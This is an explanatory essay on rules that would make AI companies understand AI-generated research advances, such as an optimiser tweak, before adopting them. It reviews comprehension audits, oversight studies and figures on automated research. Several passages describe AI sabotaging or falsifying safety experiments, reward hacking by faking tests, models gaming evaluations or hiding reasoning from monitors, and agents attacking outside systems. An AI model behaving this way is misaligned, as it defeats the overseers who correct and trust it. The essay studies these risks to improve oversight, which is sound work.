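# Requiring humans to understand AI-generated research advances before adopting them

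## What would the rule require, and who has proposed it?

AI companies improve their models through research, and AI systems now do a good part of that work by proposing changes, writing the code, running the experiments and reporting the results. This is usually called automated AI research. People usually accept a change if it scores well in tests. A comprehension rule would be stricter, letting a company adopt an AI-generated research advance only if the humans responsible for the advance could explain it. An advance here means a change to an algorithm, an architecture, a training recipe or the supporting software that makes an AI system better or cheaper to build. Adoption means using it in something that others depend on, such as a large training run, an internal tool or a released model.

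### One change to an optimiser

A language model consists of billions of numbers, its weights, and an architecture, the layout that fixes how those numbers combine to turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights. The model makes predictions about a batch of text, a program measures the error, and an optimiser then moves every weight a little in the direction that would have made the error smaller. The plainest optimiser is one line of arithmetic:

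$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, g_t$$

Here $w_t$ is a weight after $t$ steps, $g_t$ is the slope of the error with respect to that weight, and $\eta$ is the step size, which the researchers choose. Laboratories use more elaborate optimisers, many of which keep running averages of past slopes, and researchers can vary them in many ways.

Suppose an AI agent spends a weekend testing a few hundred variants of an optimiser on small models and finds one that does two new things. It shortens the step for any weight whose slope keeps changing sign, and it multiplies every step in the layers nearest the input by 1.3. Models trained this way make fewer errors on text they have not seen and do slightly better on a benchmark, a fixed set of scored tasks. The agent has also run ablations, retraining the models with one part of the change removed to measure what that part contributes. Removing the sign rule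 makes little difference, but removing the 1.3 multiplier eliminates most of the gain. A researcher now has to decide whether to use the new optimiser in the next big training run.

She could approve the change now. The error went down, the ablations look clean, and approval is only permission to adopt a change, which she can give without understanding it. But she doesn't know why the number should be 1.3 or why it should apply to the early layers, so she has no good way to tell whether the gain will hold in a model a hundred times larger. A comprehension rule would keep the optimiser out of the big run until someone responsible understood those choices well enough to judge whether it would.

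The main choice in writing such a rule is how well people must understand an advance before adopting it. A description standard would only require them to say what the agent changed, how it tested the change, what the gain depends on and how it fails. If the ablations are available, that might take an afternoon's reading. A mechanism standard would also require them to explain why the change improves results and predict when it will not. For the unexplained 1.3, that could take months or never happen.

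Even the afternoon's reading may not be enough. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that an effective "approver" of an agent's work has to judge each decision as an expert in the task would, guard against side effects, follow a plan with many steps, and keep track of the agent's goal and what it has already done. They argue that current interfaces do not support people in doing this, and that developers mostly measure success by speed, accuracy and throughput. They are writing about AI agents in general, but their argument seems to apply to an agent that has run several hundred experiments over a weekend.

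### How much of the research AI already leads

The optimiser is invented, but the division of labour is close to one that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in September 2026. Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the AI research and development inside the company, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The figure uses a scale from Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). "Leads" is AL4. At AL3 the AI collaborates, doing large portions of a task under close human direction. Anthropic worked out the shares from internal records, including Slack messages, and put more than 90 per cent of the work at AL3 or above. It put none at AL5, where a system would find a problem, solve it and deploy the solution with no human involved.

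For a comprehension rule, the wording of AL4 matters more than the percentage. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) quote the definition, in which the AI completes most of the task from a high-level request and the "human supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". They point out that none of this requires understanding. A researcher who approves the optimiser because it scores well and one who has spent a month working out why it works both fit the definition, and the index counts them alike.

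Anthropic's other numbers do not fill the gap. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August, and that software screened each action beforehand, blocking roughly one decision in 47,000. Mint adds that a separate system checks the agents' activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, of which about 50 reach a person. This monitoring is meant to catch threats and gradually worsening behaviour, and is not designed to stop an optimiser with an odd constant in it. Anthropic is also not the only company where people are removed from the work. Bodkin and colleagues also quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

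It is harder to say how much of the 26 per cent looks like the optimiser case. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It found that the company was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But according to a summary by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Anthropic redacted much of the report, including what drives the speed-up, so outsiders cannot check the findings. If METR's conclusion is right, a rule introduced today would mostly apply to changes that people and AI systems worked out together, and it can be unclear who can explain them.

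The worry behind the rule is usually called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same work better. People use the term for both this process and its endpoint. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses it for the endpoint, an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and the company writes that it is not there yet. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, meant the process when he wrote in September, in a passage that Bodkin and colleagues quote, that it "is starting to happen across the industry". A comprehension rule would apply to each step of the process, long before any system could do the whole job alone.

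### From known algorithms to a binding check

The idea of keeping AI development within what people understand is older than any of these figures. Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, describes a powerful AI that its makers build from "known, human-understood algorithms" and that does not extensively modify itself. Its advantage would come from scale, for instance from running on a very large computing cluster, and people would monitor it continuously. The builders would have to understand the algorithms and do without any they didn't understand, however useful.

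Ordinary training does not break this restriction, even though it sets billions of numbers that nobody chose. In the discussion under the entry, one defender of the idea grants that you could describe a network in training as improving itself, but thinks the algorithm stays about as intelligible as before. On that view, a developer may run "our current algorithms or minor variations on them". The optimiser with the 1.3 in it could count as a minor variation, but a thousand such variations, each made by an AI and building on the last, presumably could not. I can't find where anyone has drawn the line between the two.

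A critic in the same thread doubts that such a line exists. The critic says that researchers already use powerful computational tools, that these tools will improve, and that there is no meaningful difference between "self-modification" and AI systems doing AI design. The critic also thinks the approach is doomed unless the world becomes convinced that the situation is dire, because developers who hold back will face competitors who do not. Arbital partly concedes the point. Nobody knows how much capability self-improvement would yield, so nobody knows whether an AI under this restriction could reach an important level of capability first. Arbital gives this uncertainty as one reason the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment research group, did not study only such designs.

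By 2024, a much larger group had proposed a weaker rule. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which brings together scientists from several countries, issued a statement in Beijing that rules out any AI copying or improving itself "without explicit human approval and assistance", a line Bodkin and colleagues quote. The line does not specify which humans, and it does not mention understanding. Requiring assistance might lead to some understanding, since a person who does part of the work generally learns something about it, but a person who merely grants the computing time has arguably assisted too. Bodkin and colleagues hold that approval without understanding is meaningless, and that a laboratory can only honour the statement if its people understand what they approve. That is a reasonable argument about what the signatories ought to want, but the line itself requires only approval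 and assistance.

In the same year, *A Narrow Path*, by the campaign group ControlAI, called for a ban on AIs improving AIs. A ban and a comprehension rule might both stop the optimiser, but the ban would apply even if the researcher could explain the 1.3.

In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) addressed a gap in the Beijing wording. The criteria for meaningful human approval, they wrote, "remain unclear". They held a two-day workshop with 20 people from universities, industry, civil society and government, which produced four recommendations. One is that by the time AI agents automate most of a company's internal research and engineering, its developers should "thoroughly understand the safety-critical details" of how they train and test their systems and assure their safety. Developers should not only know the facts but "fully understand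 them". They should also not leave it to AI systems to assess safety evidence unless they have a compelling reason to trust those systems.

Clymer and colleagues are worried about sabotage. An agent with its own goals might plant something in synthetic training data, falsify a safety experiment or slip a bug into the code, and a developer who only skims the results would miss it. So their recommendation is narrower than a comprehension rule. Their list of details includes training processes, which probably covers the optimiser, but they do not settle whether a change that only lowers the error is safety-critical, and a team in a hurry would say it isn't.

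The duty falls on "developers", meaning companies, without naming anyone within them as responsible, and there are no consequences for failing to meet it. Clymer and colleagues describe their thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action", so the thresholds bind no one. It would also be hard to tell when a company had reached the relevant threshold, which they place at the point where a laboratory would lose more productivity by giving up its AI agents than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers. Anthropic's 26 per cent measures who led the work, not how much productivity would be lost without AI, but a company where AI at least collaborates on over 90 per cent of the research may well be near or past that point.

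*Position* (Lin, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tries to define the minimum understanding a person needs to oversee AI output. The concern is that people who rely on AI keep performing well while their understanding of the work decays, and that nobody notices because the AI makes up for what they have forgotten. The gap becomes a problem when something unusual happens and the overseer has to work out which assumption failed. The paper calls its minimum the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. It is the least understanding with which a person in a given role can still check an output beyond its surface plausibility, rebuild the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognise when to stop and escalate. Strength in one of these abilities does not compensate for weakness in another.

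In the optimiser case, the researcher would need to catch a flaw in the agent's experiments, reconstruct the argument for the change without an AI summary, and know what the evidence doesn't cover, such as models much larger than any the agent tried. She would not need to be able to write the code. It is less certain whether she would need to explain the 1.3. Lin and colleagues write that their threshold does not require anyone to reconstruct the AI's reasoning in full, but also that a person who cannot give the "why" behind the system's "what" without help is no longer exercising oversight. On a strict reading, the second statement comes close to a mechanism standard. They more likely mean the reasons for a decision than the reasons a neural network learns faster, since their worked examples come from software engineering, medicine and education.

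Lin and colleagues go further than Clymer and colleagues on consequences. They say an institution should confirm that people have the necessary capacities before giving them responsibility for sign-off, and check again periodically. Where people fall short, it can redesign how they work with the AI, change the human role (for example, by adding a second reviewer), or move the responsibility to people who can carry it. These measures repair the review process, but none requires the optimiser to wait in the meantime, and Lin and colleagues state that the threshold is not a regulatory proposal. They also base their claim that oversight collapses at a threshold, instead of fading gradually, on earlier literature and not on measurements of their own.

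Bodkin and colleagues adopted the idea of a floor and added a requirement to pause work that falls below it. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of research and ask the people responsible for it to explain it without AI help. If they cannot, the company must pause work on that research and the release of anything that depends on it, including for internal use, until they can. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release systems and must roll back releases already affected.

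Whoever directed the work and accepted its results answers for it, however much of it the AI did. The group can divide the knowledge among its members, as long as someone can answer for each important aspect. Together they need a deep understanding of the design, the behaviour of the code and the course of the research, and a good familiarity with the findings and their analysis. The standard is much lower for the inner workings of the model and the root causes of its behaviour, where contributors need not exceed the understanding of deep learning "that prevails in the industry".

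This is looser than a comprehension rule in one respect, because auditors examine only a sample, and an advance they don't pick can go into use with nobody able to explain it. Bodkin and colleagues accept that because they mainly fear a general loss of understanding across a laboratory, which a sample can reveal. They expect AI to produce more work than human reviewers have time to read long before it produces work too difficult for experts to follow.

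Bodkin and colleagues know of no published assurance regime for frontier AI that makes demonstrated understanding a condition of continuing. Companies' commitments to pause depend on what a model can do, or on signs that it is misaligned. Recent proposals for slowing the field add limits on computing power and a mandatory wait before a company can use a new model for AI research. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people who oversee high-risk systems be able to understand the systems' capabilities and limitations, but does not specify how well. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic repeated this promise alongside its 26 per cent figure. Neither promise includes testing whether staff understand the work.

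None of these proposals plainly demands the mechanism standard for every advance. Even the Arbital entry, the strictest about algorithms, counts methods "akin to deep learning" among the known ones. Bodkin and colleagues deliberately don't demand it, because the field does not understand deep learning well and they think it unreasonable to expect contributors to explain how and why such systems behave as they do. Their rubric asks people to explain why their code works, and an auditor could try to extend that to the 1.3, but the exemption for root causes would probably cover it. A team would likely pass if it could show what each half of the change contributes, admit that it does not know why the early layers benefit from larger steps, and say where it would expect trouble.

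## What would understanding add to approval backed by tests?

The researcher with the weekend optimiser has real evidence in the lower error and the ablations. The change met a standard that most of the agent's few hundred variants failed, so Bodkin and colleagues seem to overstate their case when they call approval without comprehension meaningless. Anyone who wants a comprehension rule has to show what she would gain from an explanation that she can't get from the scores.

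### Why a good score may not carry over

The argument starts from a limit on all testing. The agent's results support the claim that the optimiser helps small models trained for a short time, on one mixture of text and with one base step size. The researcher needs to know whether it will help a model a hundred times larger that trains for months. To infer that it will, she has to assume that the two situations are alike in every respect that affects the gain, and the scores don't show which respects those are.

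Consider two explanations of the 1.3. One is that the early layers of this architecture really do need longer steps than the rest. The other is that the agent set the base step size too low, so that lengthening the steps almost anywhere would have helped. Close to the best step size for the early layers, $\eta^*$, the error follows roughly a parabola:

$$L(\eta) \approx L_{\min} + c\left(\frac{\eta}{\eta^*} - 1\right)^2$$

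Here $L_{\min}$ is the lowest error reachable by adjusting this step size, and $c$ is how sharply the error rises on either side. Suppose the agent's base step was a fifth too low, at $0.8\,\eta^*$. The excess error is then $0.04c$. Multiplying the step by 1.3 moves it to $1.04\,\eta^*$ and cuts the excess error by 96 per cent, to $0.0016c$, so the new optimiser looks excellent. But the engineers on the big run have already tuned their step size to $\eta^*$. The same multiplier pushes their step to $1.3\,\eta^*$ and adds an error of $0.09c$, more than twice the excess error the small models started with.

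If the early layers need longer steps, the multiplier will keep helping. The weekend's scores fit both explanations, and so would another thousand scores from the same setup. To tell the explanations apart, researchers could retune the base step size separately with and without the multiplier and check whether the gain survives.

This is just another test, as a sceptic could fairly point out, and the agent could have run it over the same weekend if someone had asked. But someone had to suspect the step size first, and that takes some idea of why the change might work. Much of what understanding adds seems to be help in choosing which conditions to vary, and people still need to run the tests to learn the answer.

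Understanding also matters after adoption. Suppose that six weeks into the big run, the error jumps. An engineer who knows what the multiplier does can guess whether to suspect it, but without that knowledge can only remove recent changes one at a time, on a very expensive machine. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who describes days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

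The same engineer may have to decide whether to stop the run altogether. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. If she has the authority to stop the run but doesn't know what is going wrong, her control isn't informed. She can always stop it to be safe, but she won't do that often if each stop delays the work by a week.

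### Mistakes, exploited metrics and sabotage

A change can score well and still be bad because someone made an honest mistake, because the agent found a way to raise the score without improving anything, or because a misaligned system sabotaged the work. Understanding helps more with some of these than with others.

Bodkin and colleagues describe an honest mistake in a fictional example that an AI model drafted and they edited. A team has built software that runs many training experiments and automatically passes the best-scoring model on to other teams. Coding agents wrote about 70 per cent of it. The automated tests passed, and somebody reviewed every change, spending a normal amount of time on the reviews. An auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, and the team lead says the software leaves it out of the ranking. The code actually fills in the missing scores with the median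 of the completed runs. A broken run could therefore beat completed ones on measurements it never produced, and nobody in the room knows whether that has happened.

The story is plausible, but it only illustrates what such a gap might look like. A description standard would be enough to find this flaw, because the team only had to know what its own software did with an unfinished run, which doesn't require a theory of deep learning.

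An exploited metric is harder to spot, because the score really has gone up. Reward hacking means that an AI system earns its score in a way its developers did not intend. Bodkin and colleagues cite earlier work on agents that left implementations incomplete, faked tests or got around the controls on them. An agent that does none of this can still mislead by picking the best of many attempts. If 300 variants of an optimiser all gave no improvement, the luckiest would still beat the average by nearly three standard deviations of the run-to-run noise. A fresh test would expose the luck, but not a flaw in the scoring that the agent exploited every time.

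A person who knows why a change should work also has some idea of how much it should help. If longer steps in a few layers could plausibly cut the error by half a per cent and the agent reports five per cent, she has reason to check the scoring before accepting the result. This is one of the better arguments for asking for at least a rough mechanism.

Deliberate sabotage is different because the saboteur may also be the one explaining the change. Daniel Selsam, the OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code anymore, fears in his *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026) that models may soon systematically bias their advice on alignment, if they don't already. A researcher who learned why the 1.3 works from the agent's own write-up could pass an oral exam on it and still be wrong. Her understanding would help only if it rested on something the agent did not control, such as an ablation she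 designed and reran herself.

AI companies have also been able to look for bad intentions by reading a model's chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning it writes out as it works. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki now says that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing". Advanced models can manipulate this text, and in some cases they complete long tasks without producing any. That makes it more important for people to understand the work itself, but doesn't improve their ability to do so. Bodkin and colleagues treat comprehension as one layer, alongside control techniques meant to work even when an AI tries to defeat them. That seems right. A team that understood its own system would be harder to sabotage, but nobody has measured how much harder.

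### Are people still checking?

All this would matter less if the people who approve AI-written changes already studied them closely. Outsiders cannot see whether reviewers at the leading laboratories do this, so Bodkin and colleagues looked at open-source AI projects, where the reviews are public. They studied 224 organisations and 2,135 code repositories, with 54,000 to 162,000 merged changes a quarter, and compared the first three months of 2024 with October 2025 to June 2026. Each change was a pull request, which is a batch of edits that a programmer or an agent submits and others can comment on before someone merges it into the project.

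They counted a change as AI-assisted if it carried a visible trace of a coding agent, such as a signature in its metadata. By the second quarter of 2026, about 17 per cent of submitted changes had such a trace. This is a minimum because many tools leave none. The table gives their figures excluding 42 accounts that merged very large numbers of changes. The last two columns are calculated from their data.

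| Period and type of change | Share that another person reviewed | Human comments per 1,000 lines | Average lines per reviewed change | Human comments per reviewed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024, all changes | 77% | 3.96 | 366 | 1.45 |
| June 2026, no AI trace | 79% | 1.82 | 603 | 1.10 |
| June 2026, AI-assisted | 71% | 1.44 | 772 | 1.11 |

Comments per thousand lines fell to 46 per cent of the early-2024 rate for changes with no AI trace and to 36 per cent for AI-assisted ones. Most of that fall comes from changes getting longer. A reviewer now leaves about a quarter fewer comments on a change that is about two-thirds longer, or twice as long if it carries an agent's signature. Whether this counts as neglect depends on what is in the extra lines, because the count includes generated files and code copied from other projects, which nobody would be expected to read closely.

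The other results are less alarming. The review rate for changes with no AI trace stayed near 80 per cent throughout. AI-assisted changes got reviews less often, by a median of 8 percentage points, but the gap disappears when repositories are weighted by their number of regular contributors instead of their number of changes, so a few busy repositories probably account for it.

The 42 accounts are the most worrying part. People reviewed about half of their changes in early 2024 but only a fifth by June 2026, while the accounts' share of all merged changes grew from 5 to 15 per cent. With these accounts included, the share of merged changes that another person reviewed fell from 76 to 68 per cent. But in the 332 repositories that were active in every quarter, it rose from 76 to 78 per cent, so the drop seems to come from newer or less regularly active projects, which may always have been laxer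 about review. Bodkin and colleagues selected the accounts by volume alone and do not claim that they use AI.

Comments are also a poor measure of comprehension. A reviewer can understand a change completely and have nothing to say about it, or leave ten remarks about variable names without understanding it. Open-source projects also differ from frontier laboratories in what they build and in how much their contributors want to hide their use of AI. The study is decent evidence that review has not kept up with the amount of code. Concluding that people understand less of what they approve requires a further inference, and Bodkin and colleagues only call their figures "suggestive" of reduced attention.

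People inside the laboratories describe a more drastic change. Selsam has worked on AI for more than fifteen years, nearly five of them at OpenAI, and was an early developer of Lean, a system for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. He writes that people in the field can no longer take "true ownership" of research that the models drive, and increasingly don't want to. He says they also depend on the models more and more "even to perceive the world". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, says that people have no real choice but to ask a second copy of the company's Astra model to read what the first one produced. roon thinks people were still reading the code one or one and a half generations of models ago. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, says companies adopt AI in a series of steps. He puts Anthropic at the third, where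 people step in only when something looks wrong, and says it is pushing towards a fourth, where Claude starts most of the agents itself.

Bodkin and colleagues collected these remarks, presumably because they fit the argument, and none includes numbers. Selsam is also mainly concerned with a different problem, that models will seem aligned when they are not. But he is describing his own field, and he mentions the will to understand as well as the ability. A rule can require an explanation from someone who would rather not make the effort to understand, but the explanation will probably be worse.

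### What delegation does to understanding

If researchers could delegate work to AI and still understand it, a rule requiring them to understand it would be easy to follow and would change little. Two experiments on programmers suggest that researchers often can't do both, or at least don't.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people learning Trio, a programming library for programs that handle several tasks at once. According to Anthropic's account of the work, they recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who had used Python at least weekly for over a year and had some experience with AI coding help, but did not know Trio. Each participant used Trio to write two features, with or without an AI assistant, and then took a quiz they knew was coming. The quiz concentrated on finding bugs, reading code and explaining concepts, the skills people would need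 to check an AI's work.

The group with AI averaged 50 per cent and the group without it 67 per cent. A gap that large, about 0.74 standard deviations, would arise by chance about one time in a hundred if AI had no effect. Anthropic says the gap was widest on the debugging questions. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference was small enough that it could have been chance. On average, then, participants who used AI learned a good deal less and saved very little time.

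The experiment's participants were mostly junior engineers learning something new, while a comprehension rule would mainly apply to experienced researchers working in their own field. The experiment also measured whether people picked up a general skill, and someone can fail to learn a library but still know what their own program does.

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested that second kind of knowledge. They had 54 computer science students build a web version of a game like tic-tac-toe. One group used an agent that edited their code directly, showed them each edit to accept or reject, and summarised what it had done. The other group had a chatbot that offered only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both groups then answered twelve questions about their own code, seeing only short extracts of it.

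Students with the agent finished faster and built better games, but they understood their code less, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. Being able to review every edit did not make up for not having written the code. How well a student's game worked also barely predicted how well the student understood it. Novices with the agent handed in code as accurate as the experts', so nobody could have told from the finished page who understood it. A manager looking at a good benchmark score is in a similar position.

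But the agent users did worse on only three of the four types of question. The exception was questions about how the page would behave if someone altered a piece of the code. Those questions were the closest the study came to testing whether people can predict where a change will fail, which is what a comprehension rule is supposed to secure. In a follow-up task without the agent, the agent users were also slightly better at extending their games, because they started from better code. They did worse only after Balepur and colleagues adjusted for that advantage. So we have good evidence that people who delegate know less about their code, and weaker evidence that they are worse at the tasks that require that knowledge.

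*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports contrary evidence from a randomised experiment in which undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it, some with AI and some without. The students with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test they then took unaided, and the advantage was still there a week later. Having an AI explain a subject presumably affects learning differently from having it do the job for you. This fits Anthropic's account of the Trio experiment, in which the participants who showed stronger mastery had asked follow-up questions or requested explanations. But they chose to do that, and people who like asking questions may learn more anyway.

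None of these experiments involved an expert approving research in a field she knows. They do suggest that having someone review and accept the AI's work, as most companies already do, will not produce understanding by itself. If a laboratory wants its researchers to understand the optimiser, it will probably have to ask for that separately.

### When tests are enough

The case against the rule is that good evidence is enough without an explanation. The philosopher Eamon Duede defends a version of this in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023), arguing that scientists can make well-justified discoveries with neural networks that nobody understands, because the grounds for accepting an idea are separate from how someone came upon it. In one of his cases, mathematicians trained a network to predict one property of knots from several others, looked at which inputs it relied on,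 guessed at a relationship and then proved it. The proof justifies the theorem regardless of how the network made its predictions.

By the same reasoning, it should not matter that the 1.3 came out of a search nobody could follow. A comprehension rule is compatible with this, because it requires people to explain the advance, not the search that found it. But Duede's mathematicians eventually understood their theorem, while the researcher still does not understand the 1.3. Anyone who defends adopting it anyway has to argue that tests can justify using an optimiser in the way the proof justified accepting the theorem.

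Sometimes a proof is available. Suppose an AI rewrites a routine for multiplying matrices so that it runs a fifth faster, using a trick no engineer can follow. If a proof checker, a program that verifies every logical step, confirms that the new routine always returns the same answer as the old one, nobody needs to understand the trick. People still need to understand exactly what the checker has confirmed, because a proof about exact numbers, for instance, doesn't cover the rounding errors on a real chip. With that caveat, the opponents of the rule seem right about software with a precise specification. Their argument doesn't extend to the optimiser, because nobody knows how to state "trains better language models" precisely enough to prove it.

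Supporters of approval by tests can point to staged testing for the optimiser. The laboratory tries it on a model three times larger, then ten, then thirty, and continues only while the gain holds. This is a serious answer to the argument about untested conditions, because the last increase in size is then small. In the example of the badly set step size, a careful team would retune at each stage and see the gain disappear, having lost only some computing time.

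Selsam's statement gives this view some support, although he isn't arguing for it. He describes AI research as largely a game of improving "a few carefully chosen proxy metrics", and says that most improvements on those metrics have made models substantially more powerful. If he is right, scores have been a good guide to efficiency, and it is hard to see why a laboratory should delay an improvement that is easy to adopt and reverse until someone can explain why it works.

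However, each stage of testing catches only the failures that show up during that stage. Bodkin and colleagues point out that when a flaw in research gets into a trained model, the company has to retrain the model to remove it, and may never notice the flaw. Changes can also interact with each other. A thousand changes that each passed their own tests form 499,500 pairs, and no laboratory will test them all. Someone who knows roughly how each change works can at least guess which pairs might cause problems. So staged testing looks adequate for changes that fail quickly and visibly and that engineers can undo, such as changes to the software that serves a model to users. It looks much weaker for changes that have a slow or hidden effect on the model's weights.

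Chan and colleagues add two points in favour of automation. First, AI systems leave logs, written reasoning and records of their internal activity, so an auditor can follow their work more closely than a human colleague's, and a company can watch them continuously, which human workers would not tolerate. Second, programmers have already benefited from giving up detailed understanding. Most work in high-level languages and never look at the underlying machine instructions, which lets them write far more complex software that still does roughly what they meant.

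The comparison with programming languages is a good one, but an agent told to improve training has no specification and does not do the same thing every time, unlike the program that translates a high-level language. Somebody or something also has to read the logs, and Pachocki's warning applies to the written reasoning in them. Chan and colleagues do not claim that automation will improve oversight overall. They also list ways it could weaken oversight, such as producing results in unfamiliar mathematics or leaving fewer people with hands-on knowledge, and they propose measurements to find out which effect is larger.

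The remaining alternative is to let AI systems review each other's work, as roon describes. Bodkin and colleagues answer that nobody has shown this to be adequate, so people should keep reviewing until someone does. They note that even the groups trying to fully automate AI research admit that its safety is an open problem. Keeping human review is a sensible default for high-stakes work, but nobody has shown that it is adequate either, and a rate of one comment per six hundred lines is weak evidence that it is.

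### Understanding a method and predicting the model

A more awkward objection remains even if testing improves. Suppose the researcher finds out why early layers benefit from longer steps. She can now predict how fast the next model will learn, but she has learned almost nothing about whether it will lie to its users or try to get around its restrictions. The same optimiser can train a model that behaves well or one that doesn't, depending on the data and on what the training rewards. If the worry behind the rule is that AI systems will build dangerous successors, explaining the 1.3 doesn't address it.

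Selsam's statement supports this objection. He argues that even someone who knew every mistake the developers had made would not have predicted this particular behaviour in the recent cases where large groups of AI agents attacked outside systems. He thinks that fixing the rewards might prevent similar attacks, but that "one does not actually get what one trains for". Bodkin and colleagues effectively concede the point when they excuse contributors from explaining the root causes of a model's behaviour.

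But the objection also weakens the case for relying on tests. Selsam thinks that models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated and will behave well then, so future experiments will show almost nothing new about how they would act without human constraints. He may be too pessimistic, but if he is even partly right, a good score on a safety test is weaker evidence than a good score on prediction error, because an optimiser cannot detect an evaluation and behave better for it.

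The objection is strongest for changes that only affect efficiency. Understanding why a faster optimiser or a better schedule of step sizes works mostly helps the company avoid wasting computing resources, so a safety rule requiring it would be hard to defend. The objection is much weaker for changes to what the training rewards, to the examples of good conduct a model learns from, or to the software that grades its answers, because describing these changes already involves describing behaviour. A team should not use a new grader if it can't say which answers the grader scores highly, even though knowing this would not let the team predict everything the model will do.

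Some changes that seem only to improve efficiency also affect oversight. Suppose an AI agent finds an architecture that reaches the same benchmark scores with a third less computation, because the model does more of its reasoning internally and writes less of it down. Tests would show that the model performs as well as before with less computation. Someone who understood where the saving came from would also know that the people monitoring the model would have much less of its reasoning to read.

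## Which advances would the rule cover, and what would count as explaining one?

A laboratory would probably classify an architecture that writes down less of its reasoning as an efficiency improvement, so a rule limited to safety-related changes would not apply to it. Extending the rule to all changes would cover the architecture, but people would then also have to explain trivial changes such as corrected typos. Whoever drafts the rule needs criteria for which advances people must explain and for what counts as an explanation.

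### What should bring an advance under the rule

The obvious rule, that people must explain whatever an AI came up with, would be hard to apply now. AI at least collaborates on more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's research, so a rule triggered by any AI involvement would cover nearly all of it. The company classes none of its work as fully autonomous, so a rule limited to that level would not apply to any of it.

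People can also change the nominal authorship of an idea. A researcher who reads an agent's idea, likes it and types it in herself can fairly claim to have contributed to it. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, point out that nobody can observe whether a person really chose a hypothesis that an AI had ranked first. They think whether someone used AI matters less than whether that person can answer for the work without it. Bodkin and colleagues mention a practical version of the same problem. A company can track AI use on a researcher's own machine only if the researcher cooperates, or if the company monitors the machine closely or uses software that guesses whether an AI wrote the code.

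Their audits therefore apply to any "contribution", whether a human or an AI produced it. A contribution is a unit of research work that somebody is accountable for and that changes the company's products or beliefs. A new dataset, a change to the training recipe and the conclusion of an experiment all qualify, and one contribution can include hundreds of agent runs. Including human work makes sense given the harm they have in mind, because a flaw in a training recipe does the same damage whoever wrote it. Researchers must therefore also be able to explain their own ideas, a requirement that some well-known human inventions might not have met.

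Including beliefs matters because they can change the next model even when nobody adopts anything. For example, an agent's experiments might convince a team that a certain kind of data is useless, so the team stops collecting it. A rule that covered only adoption would miss this.

Covering only gains above a certain size would keep the number of cases manageable, since few advances save a lot of computing. But twenty changes that each save 1 per cent save 18 per cent together, and a threshold of 2 per cent would exempt all of them. This could happen without any cheating, because agents that test hundreds of variants will tend to find many small improvements. The size of a gain is also a poor guide to the risk. A change to the software that grades a model's answers may alter how the model behaves without affecting its score on any benchmark.

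Sorting advances by type would focus effort where it matters most, on changes to what the training rewards, what the model reads and how much of its reasoning people can see. But someone has to sort the advances before anyone has explained them, and the architecture that hides its reasoning would have been misclassified. In a survey that Bodkin and colleagues cite, a researcher made a similar complaint about red lines for automated AI research: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger that prompted it.

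The stage of adoption is the easiest trigger to check. Agents could try anything on small models, and the rule would apply only when the company was about to adopt a change. Bodkin and colleagues want their auditors to watch for the same moments, and note that companies already track projects that use a lot of computing power, so it would be hard to use an unexplained optimiser in a big run without anyone noticing. But by the time of the check, the team may have used the optimiser in its small experiments for months, and everything it has concluded from them depends on that optimiser. Heidari and Mohseni offer a partial remedy for scientific papers. They suggest that authors should say when their argument relies on a finding nobody understands. A laboratory could label its experiment records in the same way.

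Stage seems to be the best of the four triggers, and the type of change seems the best way to decide how much people must explain. Heidari and Mohseni would give priority to findings whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, and to those that many other findings depend on. An optimiser planned for a large training run meets both criteria, while a faster way to draw the team's charts meets neither.

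Heidari and Mohseni would not necessarily hold the optimiser back. They allow people to use "verified" findings, which have passed accepted checks, while work continues to make them "understood", meaning that people can also explain, defend and contest them. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a full account of how it works, and still use lithium without one. The evidence for the optimiser is weaker, because a clinical trial tests a drug on the kind of patient who will take it, whereas the weekend's experiments on small models are closer to testing a drug on mice. Heidari and Mohseni are also stricter about research methods, saying that researchers should adopt a method only once they understand it well enough to judge whether it fits the problem. An optimiser is a finding when the agent reports it and a method when the laboratory trains with it, so their framework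 seems to give two answers on whether the laboratory may use it before understanding it.

### Programs, numbers, data and networks

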